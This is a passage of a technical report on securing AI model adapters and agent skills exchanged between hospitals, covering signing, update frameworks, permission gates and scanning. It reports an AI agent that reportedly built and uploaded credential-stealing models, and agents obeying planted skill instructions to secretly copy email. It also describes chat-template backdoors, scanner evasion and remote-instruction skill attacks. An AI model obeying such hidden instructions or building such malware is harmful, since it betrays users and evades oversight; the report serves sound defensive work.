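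An A2A agent can also pause mid-task to ask for authorisation. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) notes that the specification deliberately leaves open what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts and how to revoke it. If Birch needed a doctor's approval to release an adapter, the hospitals would have to decide themselves whether the approval also covered next month's version.

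Authorisation is optional in MCP. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), a server that requires it refuses any client that connects over the web without a token and directs the client to an authorisation server. The client obtains approval there and receives an access token for one named MCP server. Other servers must reject that token, so an intruder who stole it from Birch could not use it at a third hospital. The intruder could still use it at Birch until it expired, because this kind of token works for whoever holds it.

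The Model Context Protocol (2026) release of 28 July removed the protocol's own opening handshake and its sessions, so any copy of a server can answer any request. Each request now carries the client's name and capabilities. The change makes large services easier to run, but terms agreed in one request no longer carry over to the next by default. To carry them over, Birch would have to issue a reference to the terms, and Alder would include that reference in later requests. Birch should accept the reference only when it comes with Alder's own token, or anyone who saw the reference could claim the same terms.

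### Proposals for trust between organisations

A token from one hospital usually isn't recognised at another, so King and colleagues place a gateway at each organisation's boundary to exchange the caller's token for one that the other side accepts. Mutual authentication must take place on both sides of the gateway. If the gateway decrypts traffic to inspect it, the TLS connection ends there, so Alder's handshake authenticates the gateway and not Birch. King and colleagues therefore require any gateway that adds its own signature to preserve proof of the original sender's signature.

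*Cross-Domain Interoperability Framework for AI Agent Collaboration* (Cui, 2026) gives more attention to the terms. Two organisations first find each other through a discovery service, then exchange descriptions of their capabilities and policies, and finally negotiate an agreement and exchange signed certificates for it. If their policies conflict, they reveal only the relevant parts and agree a merged policy for that collaboration. Cui's sample description of an agent includes its accuracy, file formats and legal constraints, but not its base model, which hospitals exchanging adapters would need to add.

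Larsson's proposal is aimed mainly at agents within an organisation. Before one agent trusts another, it checks the other's certificate, permitted scope and rank (from intern to partner), and logs the result.

Most of these documents are Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit to the IETF and which lapse after six months unless renewed. The IETF has formed a working group, Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT), to write a standard for attested TLS. Progress has been slow. According to the group's November 2025 minutes, 10 participants had read a draft under discussion for adoption and 16 had not. *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT) Architecture* (Ritz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) has since proposed an overall design. The drafts below are all individual submissions, not adopted standards.

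| Draft | Subject | Version and expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| King and colleagues | Authentication and permissions between organisations | March 2026; 16 September 2026 |
| Cui | Negotiation of trust and policy | February 2026; 15 August 2026 |
| Larsson | Agent identity, permissions and inherited knowledge | April 2026; 5 October 2026 |
| Mihalcea and colleagues | Goals and uses of attestation | June 2026; 7 December 2026 |
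| Ritz and colleagues | Overall design for attestation | July 2026; 5 January 2027 |
| Sardar | When to attest | July 2026; 7 January 2027 |
| Sheffer and colleagues | Evidence inside the TLS handshake | August 2026; 6 February 2027 |
| Sardar and colleagues | The case against evidence inside the handshake | August 2026; 28 February 2027 |

### What a handshake cannot establish

A handshake shows a system's identity and what software it runs, but not whether the knowledge it offers is sound. Birch could pass every step and still send an adapter that leaves out drug allergies, because approved software can still send a bad adapter.

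Larsson acknowledges that the weights of openly shared models may contain hostile behaviour that neither code review nor certificates can detect. The draft requires the organisation using a model to compare the model's hash with the one the developer published, but this detects only changes made after the developer published the hash.

Larsson is stricter about the lessons that a retiring agent leaves to its successor. The successor must verify the signature and independently confirm the lessons before trusting them. Lessons that an agent learned by itself must come with a record of how much experience they are based on, how they were tested and how widely they are likely to apply. If a lesson has a low rating, the successor should treat it as a hypothesis. Because the sender supplies the record, a dishonest one could give its lessons a high rating, so the receiver would still have to run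 its own tests.

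## Signing a packet and checking it on arrival

A handshake protects a packet only while the packet crosses the connection. Birch's adapter may sit for months on a public model-sharing site before Alder downloads it, and then on a hospital server that many people can reach. A digital signature stays with the files, so Alder can check them wherever they came from.

*Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) argues that models need the same protection as other software. A model depends on its training data much as a program depends on code libraries, and training resembles building a program from source code. An attacker can tamper with the data or the training, or replace the finished file. Researchers had already found over a hundred instances of malware on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, and 1,681 leaked access tokens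 for the site that could have let attackers upload models under other people's names.

Meiklejohn and colleagues also consider the opposing view that other problems are more urgent, the tools are still immature and protection adds too much overhead. They answer the last objection with measurements. On a powerful server, hashing and signing a 30 GB model took 1.48 seconds. The largest model they tried, at 2,276 GB, took about 32 minutes. Their cases are weaker evidence for signing in particular, because someone who uploads malware under their own name can also sign it.

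### Signing three files

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is an open standard from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. Suppose Birch's adapter packet has three files. Birch's software first computes a hash of each one (the hashes below are invented and shortened).

| File | Contents | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| adapter_model.safetensors | 34 MB of weights | 7c1a…e904 |
| adapter_config.json | Rank, base model and strength of the adapter's effect | b25f…1d37 |
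| README.md | Version, licence and training sources | 40e8…9ac2 |

For very large files, the software that Meiklejohn and colleagues wrote can split the file into chunks C₁ to Cₙ, by default 1 GB each, and hash them in parallel. It then joins the results and hashes them again:

file hash = H(H(C₁) ‖ H(C₂) ‖ … ‖ H(Cₙ))

The software then writes each file's path and hash into a manifest, a list of everything in the packet, and signs the manifest. One short signature therefore protects all three files. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) warns that if each file were signed separately, someone could combine signed files that were never meant to work together, such as version 2's settings and version 3's weights.

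The signature goes into a separate file, usually called model.sig, together with the manifest and anything the receiver needs to check the signature, such as a certificate. Keeping the signature separate leaves the original files unchanged, so the method works with any model format (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*).

A manifest protects only the files it lists. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), developers often sign only some files, such as the weights, and leave out the templates and settings that also affect how a model behaves. Signing and checking the whole bundle would stop the attack the paper describes, but open model hubs rarely do it.

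### Long-lived keys and short-lived certificates

Birch can sign with a private key that it keeps for years, and Alder can get the matching public key from the registry. This is simple, but anyone who steals the private key can sign packets as Birch until receivers stop trusting that key.

Sigstore, an open-source signing service that OMS supports, removes the need to keep a key:

1. Birch's software creates a new pair of keys for this one signature.
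2. It logs in to an identity provider, such as Google, Microsoft or GitHub, and receives a token that confirms its identity.
3. Sigstore's certificate authority checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the new public key to that identity. The certificate typically lasts 10 minutes.
4. Birch signs the manifest and sends the signature and certificate to a transparency log, a public record that accepts new entries but never changes old ones.
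5. The log returns proof that it contains the entry. Birch no longer needs the private key and can delete it.

The log stores its entries in a Merkle tree. It hashes them in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one root hash remains. To prove that Birch's entry is in the tree, the log gives Alder the neighbouring hash at each level, and Alder uses these to recompute the root. In a log with a million entries, the proof needs only about 20 hashes.

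Alder can still verify the signature years later, because the log entry shows that Birch signed while the certificate was valid. After a theft, the entry also provides the independent date a receiver needs to separate Birch's earlier packets from the thief's.

| | Long-lived key | Sigstore |
|---|---|---|
| What the sender must protect | A private key, for years | A login account |
| What the receiver must know | The sender's public key, or an authority that certifies it | The sender's identity and identity provider |
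| What a thief can do | Sign until receivers reject the key | Sign for as long as the thief controls the account |
| How the sender might notice | A forged packet turns up | An unexpected entry appears in the log |
| What outsiders can see | Nothing, unless the sender publishes it | Who signed and when, unless the sender uses a private log |

Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* presents the log as a defence against a rogue employee who tries to release a model in the company's name. The log doesn't prevent this, but it leaves a record that the company can find. Meiklejohn and colleagues compare it to Certificate Transparency, which followed a 2011 break-in at the certificate authority DigiNotar and lets website owners spot certificates they never requested. Both work only if someone checks the logs. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation for the signing software, tells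 signers to watch the log for their own identity, but a small hospital might never do so.

### The check on arrival

Alder gives its software the three files, the signature file, and the signer identity it expects, such as models@birch.example. Alder must get that identity from the registry or a contract, because if it accepted whatever identity came with the packet, an attacker could sign with their own account and pass the check.

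The software first checks that the signature is valid, that the certificate names the expected identity and that the log contains the entry. It then hashes the three files again and compares the results with the manifest.

Suppose an attacker has changed one byte in the settings file, raising the adapter's strength from 16 to 96. The adapter still loads, but its effect on the base model is six times as strong. The weights and the README still match the manifest, but the settings file now has the hash e36d…5b80 instead of b25f…1d37, so the check fails and Alder rejects the packet.

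The attacker could put the new hash into the manifest, but then Birch's signature would no longer match. Signing the new manifest from another account would produce a valid signature with the wrong identity. In a similar test, Red Hat deleted the settings file from a signed model in IBM's Granite family. The check failed with the message "Signature mismatch".

An attacker who controls the storage can also delete the signature. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) therefore proposes that a system refuse to start if the signature is missing or the checking software crashes. A mode that only warns may help an organisation introduce checks gradually, but it gives no protection. However, the strict mode lets the same attacker stop the model from starting.

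The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry group that includes Google, NVIDIA and Microsoft, recommends checking a file right after downloading it and again just before loading it. The second check catches changes made on the receiver's disk. It takes almost no time for a 34 MB adapter but can be slow for a full model. Kliukovkin found that hashing a 140 GB file during the download added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, while reading it again afterwards added 53%.

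### Unsafe packets that pass

Suppose version 2 of Birch's adapter misread some drug doses and version 3 fixed the fault. An attacker who controls the download site could offer version 2 with its original signature. The files match the manifest and the signer's identity is correct, so the check passes. Kliukovkin points out that a policy that checks only the signer accepts anything the signer has ever signed, including a different model.

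As with AGNTCY's records, deleting version 2 from one site leaves copies on other sites valid. Sigstore's log doesn't help find those copies because it records who signed a file but not which registry distributed it (*Cryptographic Registry Provenance*, 2026).

A packet can also be harmful before its owner signs it, for example because an intruder has corrupted the training data. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite a 2024 report that ByteDance had fired an intern for interfering with training. A signature added after such interference would protect the damaged model from further changes.

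The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing a model as soon as training ends and again at publication. The first signature makes it harder for an insider to swap the model before publication, but it doesn't help if the training was compromised.

The coalition treats a signature as support for a claim by a named party. The claim may be that a file has a certain hash, that a certain process produced it, or that it has some property, such as a test score. The receiver decides whose claims to accept and can stop trusting anyone who makes a false one. This helps after a failure but does little for the first hospital to load a backdoored adapter.

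### Version pinning, freshness and stolen keys

The simplest defence against an outdated packet is version pinning, in which the receiver accepts only an approved hash. A packet usually has several files, so Kliukovkin pins the hash of the manifest. If Alder pins version 3, an attacker can't substitute version 2 or any other packet from Birch. A receiver might also use pinning to guard against abandoned names.

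But Alder can't tell from a pin that Birch has found a fault in version 3 and published version 4. Alder needs a recent signed statement from Birch to know whether a version is still current. Kliukovkin, whose design applies OMS signatures to a widely used model-serving platform, still lists this kind of freshness as an open question.

The Update Framework (TUF), originally designed for software updates, supplies such statements. It divides the work among four signed files, usually with different keys:

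| File | What it contains | What it helps to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The keys allowed to sign each file, and how many must sign | Misuse of stolen keys |
| Targets | The available packets and their hashes | Altered packets |
| Snapshot | The current version numbers of the targets lists | Combinations of lists that never existed together |
| Timestamp | A pointer to the latest snapshot, with a short expiry time | Hiding new versions from the receiver |

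In a rollback attack, an attacker sends a receiver older files than it has already seen. Each TUF file has a version number, and the receiver records the highest one and rejects anything lower. A new receiver has no recorded version to compare against, but it still rejects an expired timestamp. If the timestamp lasts one day, an attacker who only replays old files can hide version 4 for at most about a day.

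TUF also limits the damage from stolen keys. Birch's hospital could give root keys to five people and require three of them to sign any change, so a thief with two keys couldn't change anything. The timestamp key is easier to steal because it has to be online to sign so often, but a thief who had it couldn't approve a new adapter and could only delay notice of one.

An attacker who gains control of the snapshot file could instead raise its version numbers so high that every genuine update looks like a rollback. The Update Framework calls this a fast-forward attack. To recover, the root key holders replace the stolen keys, and receivers then discard their stored version numbers.

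Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls the regular timestamps "by far the most controversial part of TUF", because they address a fairly narrow threat. They also depend on a signing service, and if it stops for long, receivers will start rejecting good packets. For two hospitals that exchange an adapter twice a year, a pinned hash and a phone call would probably be enough. TUF makes more sense when hundreds of receivers update automatically.

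### When the receiver changes the packet

A signature covers exact bytes, so it no longer matches if the receiver changes them. If Alder keeps Birch's adapter as a separate file, it can check the signature every time it loads the adapter. Once Alder merges the adapter into its base model, neither Birch's signature nor the base model developer's matches the result. Further training has the same effect.

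The Coalition for Secure AI wants whoever makes such a change to sign the new version. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* says that only the changed parts should need measuring again. A manifest with a hash for each file makes this possible, but merging an adapter may change most of the weight files.

The new signature shows who made the merged model, but not that they made it correctly from the signed parts. Another party with the same base model and adapter could check this by repeating the merge and comparing hashes. It usually couldn't check fine-tuning this way, because it wouldn't have the private training data.

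Quantisation should be easier to repeat. It stores weights with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16, so that a model fits on a smaller machine. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most downloaded collections of files in GGUF, a common format for quantised models. None recorded enough information for an outsider to reproduce a file exactly.

No collection included details of the environment in which its publisher built the quantisation software. Some builds multiply and add in one step and round once, while others round after each step. This tiny difference can change the scale chosen for a block of weights, and so the stored values. An outsider whose copy doesn't match therefore can't tell whether someone tampered with the file or just used a different computer.

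The gap looks fixable. Liu and Tsai supplied two details missing from four better-documented collections, the rounding setting and the exact number format for each part of the model. They then reproduced seven of eight files exactly on one type of processor. Changing the rounding setting worsened a standard measure of text prediction by 0.06%, too little to distinguish from chance.

Publishers would also have to share the calibration file that guides quantisation. When Liu and Tsai recomputed one from the same text, the numbers differed slightly, and using it changed 141 of the model's 335 weight tables. Even an exact match would not show that the model is safe, since faithfully quantising a malicious model gives a malicious result.

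### Chained records

Lifecycle attestation is meant to preserve a packet's history as the packet changes. Each party signs a statement about its own step and includes the hash of the previous statement. Changing an earlier statement would break its link to the next one.

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a chain that covers training data, weights, quantisation, deployment and individual outputs. An auditor could start from one of Alder's answers and work back to the training data. The proposal is an individual Internet-Draft, not an adopted standard, and its March version expired on 2 October 2026.

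The statement about training data contains the root of a Merkle tree built from all the documents, so Birch could prove that it used a particular document without revealing the others. Meiklejohn and colleagues also want developers to be able to prove that they did not use a given document. This could help a hospital show that it had left out data from patients who refused consent.

These proofs concern the list the developer signed and don't show that the developer trained on that list and nothing else. Cryptographers have designed proofs of correct training that keep the data private, but Meiklejohn and colleagues found in 2025 that none had scaled to large models at a reasonable cost.

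Sharif's chain also has weaknesses. Its training statement has a place for the results of screening for poisoned data, but the developer supplies them. For quantised models, the chain checks the error in each layer against a limit, but Liu and Tsai note that a small, targeted change can stay below such a limit. Each statement refers to one previous statement, whereas a merged adapter has at least two parents, so hospitals that merge each other's adapters would need a format that can refer to more than one previous statement.

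Many existing models would lack the first links in any case. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that 29.6% of 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face named a base model in their metadata and 7.1% named training datasets. Some of the other models have no base model to name, but every trained model has training data. The Coalition for Secure AI accordingly treats chaining as a second stage, after basic signing. Its third stage adds detailed signed records that software can check against an organisation's rules.

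### Who signs and who checks

Some large developers now sign their models. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has used OMS for all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. IBM signs Granite models through Sigstore and tells users which identity to expect, but still calls the feature experimental.

When researchers last measured signing on Hugging Face, fewer than 2% of models used the site's own signing feature, which relies on long-lived keys. The figures, from 2023 and 2024 studies cited by Meiklejohn and colleagues, are old and exclude OMS signatures.

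Experience with other software suggests that optional signing with such keys stays rare. The Python Package Index stopped supporting one kind of signature in 2023, after few developers had used it and many of the signatures could not be verified. Maven Central, a repository for Java software, requires every publisher to sign. Meiklejohn and colleagues propose that model hubs sign models by default during upload, which would spare developers the extra work.

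Many receivers probably skip the signature check, though there appear to be no published figures on how many. Kliukovkin wrote in July 2026 that enforcing signatures when a system downloads a model "remains manual". NVIDIA's software for running models automatically compares downloaded files with their expected checksums, but NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* describes the signature check as a separate procedure that requires the user to install another tool.

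## Malicious code and instructions inside packets

Even a correctly signed packet can be dangerous to open. Some packets contain programs that run when the receiver loads them, and others contain written instructions that an AI agent follows. Either can do damage before the receiver has tested whether the packet is useful.

### How loading a packet can run code

Many models come as pickle files, the Python programming language's own format for saving data. A pickle file is a list of steps for rebuilding the saved data, and a step can call almost any Python function, including one that runs commands on the machine. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *PickleBall* that public warnings about the format go back to 2011, and that almost all malicious models on Hugging Face used it. If Birch's adapter were a pickle file, opening it could run hostile code on Alder's machine before any weights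 reached the model.

A model with an unusual design may also include its own Python files, which build the model on the receiver's machine. These custom loader files run if the receiver turns on the "trust_remote_code" setting. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) compares loading such a model to running a stranger's script.

Chat templates are a less obvious place for malicious code. A chat template is a small program that runs before every reply and puts the conversation into the format the model requires, with markers that show who is speaking. An attacker can add a few lines that insert a hidden instruction whenever the user's message contains a trigger phrase. The model's weights stay the same, and the user never sees the added instruction.

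Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested this on 18 models in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*. With the trigger present, the models' average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. Without it, their performance did not measurably change. Filters that inspect users' messages and retrieved documents did not help, because the template adds its text as part of the system's own instructions. The attack also tended to work better on models that follow instructions more faithfully. Some of the researchers work for Pillar Security, a security company, but the paper describes the method in enough detail for others to check it.

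A skill's instructions can themselves be the attack. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an email skill containing an instruction to send the attacker a hidden copy of every message, without asking the user or mentioning it. A person would probably refuse, but an agent may obey. Of the 632 harmful features labelled in the malicious skills studied, 84.2% were in the instruction files. Scripts in a skill usually run with all the permissions of the user who installed it.

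### How many malicious packets researchers have found

Counts of malicious skills vary widely with where researchers look and how much proof they require. Liu and other university researchers collected 98,380 skills from two public registries in January 2026. Software flagged 4,287 as suspicious. The researchers ran each one in an isolated environment for up to 60 seconds, with fake passwords and keys as bait. After reviewing the 762 that behaved suspiciously, they confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the collection. One actor had made 85 of the 157 (54.1%), mostly by reusing the same text under different brand names. The registries later removed all 157.

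The true number was probably higher. When Liu and colleagues re-examined 413 of the 4,130 suspicious skills they had not confirmed, they classed 1.9% as attacks that their test had missed. At that rate, the 4,130 would include about 80 missed attacks. Another 93.2% of the 413 contained triggers that had not gone off within 60 seconds, and some of those may also have been malicious. Liu and colleagues did not run the other 94,093 skills in the collection, because nothing in them matched the software's list of suspicious patterns.

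Security vendors report higher rates. Snyk had scanned 3,984 skills by 5 February 2026 and confirmed that 76 of them, or 1.9%, were malicious, according to VentureBeat. *Technical Report* (2026), the first-hand account of that work, counts copies of the same skill separately, and the reviewers did not have time to check every skill their software flagged. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a March report by Cisco, another vendor, that a single campaign had planted over 800 malicious skills in the ClawHub registry, about 20% of its contents.

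Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of registry. Snyk drew mainly on ClawHub, while Liu and colleagues used two other registries. A total in the hundreds for ClawHub is plausible, since *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected 703 malicious skills from it. Neither the 20% nor the 0.16% is a reliable estimate for a registry that nobody has examined.

The largest recent scan of models covered all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) reported five malicious models from two actors, which had been downloaded 2,428 times by the next day. There may have been fewer victims than the title suggests, because Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people.

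One of the two actors hid a remote-access program in unused space at the end of two model files. Days later, the actor changed the chat templates so that the models would prompt users to run a command that unpacked the program. A check of only the original templates would have missed this change.

All five were GGUF models, so the figure does not cover everything dangerous on the site. In a sample of only 10,023 popular repositories, *DITTO* (2026) found 21 pickle files that Hugging Face's scanner had labelled unsafe, although that label does not prove malicious intent.

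Two days before Düzgün's scan, the security vendor JFrog reported models that stole passwords and keys from any machine that loaded them. JFrog's report, *The Agent That Robbed Itself*, as summarised by ThreatRoundup, concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested the models. The first model contained attack code in its loader files, pickle files and chat template. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the agent's own machine and published the agent's keys.

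Five hours later, the same account posted a model with no weights, and Hugging Face's checks gave no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day. JFrog found no sign that the models had stolen anything from a real victim.

### Formats that hold only numbers

The simplest defence is to accept weights only in a format that cannot contain a program. Hugging Face released one, safetensors, in 2022. It stores the weight values and the labels needed to arrange them, and Kellas and colleagues report that independent security audits support its reputation as a secure format. It protects only part of a packet, however:

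| Part of the packet | Possible harm | Effect of using safetensors |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle weights | Code runs when the file opens | Removes the risk, if nobody loads an old pickle copy |
| Unused space after the weights | Hides a program for later use | The loader refuses a file with leftover data |
| Custom loader files | Code runs while the model loads | None |
| Chat template | Hidden instructions reach the model | None, because the template is in a separate file |
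| The weight values | Learned backdoors | None |

Birch's adapter already uses safetensors, so Alder can refuse any other format without losing anything. But in March 2025, 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads still contained a pickle file. By October 2026, *DITTO* found pickle files in 929 of its 10,023 repositories, or 9.3%. That sample included only recently created repositories, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that new publishers are moving away from pickle. Older files will stay in use for years, and publishers often leave a pickle copy beside the safetensors version.

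A receiver that has to open a pickle file can use a restricted loader, which permits only functions on an approved list. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, has used its restricted loader by default since version 2.6. Kellas and colleagues found that 219 (15.4%) of 1,426 popular repositories offering only pickle files had at least one model that this loader would reject. Some software libraries switch the loader off so their models will work, which leaves the user without this protection.

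Kellas and colleagues built an alternative, PickleBall, that creates a separate list of approved functions for each library. In their tests it blocked all 84 malicious models but loaded only 79.8% of 252 harmless ones. An attacker might also be able to do damage using only approved functions.

### Scanning

Scanners look for signs of an attack before anyone loads the packet. Hugging Face scans pickle files for functions that could be dangerous. Of the 8,859 files in *DITTO*'s sample with a valid result, the scanner labelled 5,840 safe, 21 unsafe and 2,998 "caution", so users had to judge a third of the files themselves. Scanners can also miss harmful models. Kellas and colleagues made two that passed two leading scanners, one by using functions missing from the scanners' lists and the other by calling listed functions indirectly.

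Chat templates mostly escape these checks. Fogel and colleagues uploaded poisoned models to Hugging Face, and its scan finished without flagging them. The researchers later removed the models. They reported the problem to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, a program for running models locally, but neither had committed to a fix by publication.

A receiver can do better by comparing the template with the one the original developer published. This takes little effort, and the added lines stand out. But organisations often customise templates for good reasons, so on a large site the comparison would raise many false alarms. It works best for a receiver like Alder, which uses only a few models and can investigate every difference.

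Scanners for skills have a harder job, because they must judge ordinary language as well as code. *MalSkillBench* tested several on roughly 3,950 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills. Three of the results show the trade-off:

| Scanner | Malicious skills missed | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SkillScan | 3,374 (about 85%) | 244 (about 6%) |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 2,814 (about 71%) | 82 (about 2%) |
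| Sentry Skill Scanner | 64 (about 2%) | 937 (about 23%) |

Even the third scanner's low miss rate applies only to attacks that already existed. An attacker who can run the same scanner can keep changing a skill until it passes. *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026) describes how staff at the security company Trail of Bits got malicious skills past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners used by the registry skills.sh. Three of their four test skills took less than an hour to devise and build.

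Scanners also limit what they read, partly to save money. VentureBeat reports that three major skill scanners ignore a skill's test files, even though a developer's tools may run those files. Stricter rules would catch more attacks but would also block legitimate skills. Trail of Bits found that Anthropic's official skills for office documents use a technique that would look highly suspicious in a stranger's skill. Trail of Bits therefore advises organisations to choose skills from collections that someone they trust has reviewed, rather than rely on a scanner's verdict.

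### Rebuilding the packet

A receiver can copy only the permitted parts of a file into a new one instead of looking for bad parts. Düzgün's free tool does this for GGUF files, keeping the same weights but leaving out the poisoned template and any data hidden around the weights. This can remove a hidden program that no scanner recognises. However, the evidence comes from Düzgün, who wrote the tool, and the method doesn't change anything inside the weights, including learned backdoors. Düzgün also mentions earlier research that hid malware in the least significant digits of the weights. A rebuilt file would still contain that malware, although it would do nothing unless another program extracted and ran it.

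ClawHub applies a similar idea to skills by accepting only certain file types, which exclude compiled programs and archives. Trail of Bits judges that this rules out many attacks without making skills much less useful. Harmful instructions in plain text still get through, because skills are supposed to contain text.

Alder would have to check Birch's signature before rebuilding the packet, then sign the result with its own key.

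### Loading in isolation first

The receiver can next load the packet on a machine or in a container (a walled-off environment for running software) that holds nothing worth stealing. In Liu and colleagues' count, at most 1.1% of the alerts from pattern matching alone were correct, compared with 99.6% when isolated runs and human review were added. The 99.6% figure came from a test set in which half the skills were malicious. A real registry has a far smaller share of malicious skills, so more of its alerts would be false.

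The test can miss malicious code that stays inactive until something triggers it. Two of the malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed did nothing until they received a particular codeword. An attacker can also write code that detects a test environment and does nothing harmful there. Longer runs with realistic tasks would help, but no test can try every possible trigger.

The isolated machine also needs strict network limits. The models in JFrog's report sent stolen data to a repository on Hugging Face, a site that model servers often need to reach. ThreatRoundup recommends letting these servers download from the site but not upload to it.

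Attackers also target the machines that process packets. In July 2026, attackers used a malicious dataset to run code inside Hugging Face's systems, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*. Hugging Face later published a timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026).

### Content that arrives after the check

All of these checks examine the packet only as it is when they are run. In June 2026, the security firm AIR showed that they can provide little assurance if the packet refers to something outside itself. AIR published a skill that helped users design a web page with one of Google's tools. The skill included an instruction for the agent to install the tool by following the documentation at a link, but the link led to a website that AIR controlled.

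At first the site showed the genuine documentation, and every scanner AIR tried marked the skill as safe. After people had installed it, AIR replaced the page with instructions for agents to download and run a script. The script only sent AIR the user's email address, but a real attacker could have used the same access to read files or reach other systems.

The Hacker News (2026) notes that the claimed reach of about 26,000 agents comes from AIR alone, and that AIR was launching a marketplace for vetted skills at the time. The method is easier to confirm. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, examined the skill file, which was still online in September, and found no malicious line in it. Only the address was wrong, since telling an agent to rely on the current documentation and not to bother the user with installation details is normal for a new tool.

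Signing and version pinning would not have helped here because the skill file never changed. The receiver has to put everything the skill needs in the packet, check it there and block the agent from fetching more instructions or code. If Alder's skill depends on a documentation page, the hospital can save a copy, review it and include its hash in the manifest.

Nobody appears to have measured how well this rule works in practice, but evidence from known malicious skills suggests that it would stop many attacks. Of the 157 malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed, 118 (75%) downloaded and ran code from elsewhere. In *MalSkillBench*'s collection, 607 of 703 (86.3%) included instructions for the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite first. Under the rule, however, saved documentation goes out of date. The rule also cannot cover skills meant to read live web pages or incoming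 email, which may contain hostile instructions too.

Some attackers change the skill itself. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes a campaign found by the security vendor Zenity Labs, in which attackers published harmless copies of existing skills and, once people were using them, added code to steal passwords and keys. Zenity counted more than 1.7 million installations for one family of skills, though one user may account for several. Pinning would have kept the harmful update out. People who had already received it had to delete their own copies, even after the skills were removed from the registry.

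### No new permissions from an import

Some malicious packets will get past every check, so the receiver also needs to limit what they can do. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) notes that an agent without permission to change protected data cannot delete it, whatever hidden instruction it has picked up. Scanning a model cannot give the same assurance, because someone may plant the instruction in the agent's memory after the scan.

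An agent should be able to learn new ways to use its existing permissions from an imported packet, but the packet should not give it new permissions. If Birch's skill tries to send data outside the hospital and Alder has no permission to do so, the request should fail until a person at Alder's hospital approves it.

*Governed Individuation* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) turns this rule into a formal guarantee. The agent's operator fixes a list of permitted effects, called the ceiling, and anyone can check its hash when the agent starts. The agent may then learn new skills freely, but a gate checks each action before it takes effect. The gate checks what the action would do rather than what it is called, so renaming a forbidden action does not get it through. Only an update signed by the operator can raise the ceiling.

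The gate must also check combinations of permitted actions. Suppose Alder may read patient notes and may send messages to other hospitals. A new skill could combine the two and send the notes to another hospital. Each action is within the ceiling, so a gate that checked them separately would allow the skill. Qin and colleagues treat the flow of data from one action to the other as a separate effect, which the operator would have to permit.

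Their main theorem limits the chance that any action in a run goes beyond the ceiling:

P(an action exceeds the ceiling) ≤ δ_A + δ_impl + δ_hash

The first term is the chance that the gate underestimates an action's effects at some point in the run. The second is the chance that something bypasses the gate, and the third is the chance that someone swaps the list without changing its hash. Nothing the agent has learned appears in the formula. A malicious skill can change which actions the agent attempts, but every attempt must still pass the same gate. The proof assumes that the agent's learned parts cannot alter the gate, the ceiling or the store of signatures.

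In practice, most of the uncertainty is in the first term. Qin and colleagues tried 32 ways of disguising forbidden actions. A filter based on names and stated intentions let 75% through, while a monitor that followed each action as it ran let none through. But a monitor that fails a few per cent of the time could easily have got the same result in only 32 attempts. The researchers also say that nobody has solved the general problem of predicting what arbitrary commands and scripts will do.

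Permission limits do not prevent misuse of access that the agent needs for its job. The skill that secretly copied emails needed only permission to send email, which any email assistant must have. An adapter that makes a model leave out drug allergies needs no permissions, because the harm is in the model's answers.

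## Hidden behaviour in imported weights and adapters

An adapter can carry an attack even if it contains no code or written instructions. For example, a backdoor that makes a model leave drug allergies out of its answers could arrive in a safe file format with a valid signature.

### How numbers can hold a backdoor

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) compares a backdoor to a conditional instruction that a model has learned. The instruction exists only as a pattern in the weights.

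An adapter of rank 1 shows how this can work. Its matrix A is a single row *a* and its matrix B is a single column *b*, so for an input *x* it adds:

BA*x* = *b*(*a*·*x*)

The product *a*·*x* is a single number that measures how closely the input *x* matches the pattern in *a*. If it is close to 0 for ordinary notes, the adapter changes almost nothing. If the trigger raises it to 10, the adapter adds 10*b*, which may be enough to change the answer. To a reader, *a* and *b* look like any other rows and columns of numbers.

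Real backdoors involve many matrices. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Separate internal features detected the trigger, carried the signal through the model and tracked the new language.

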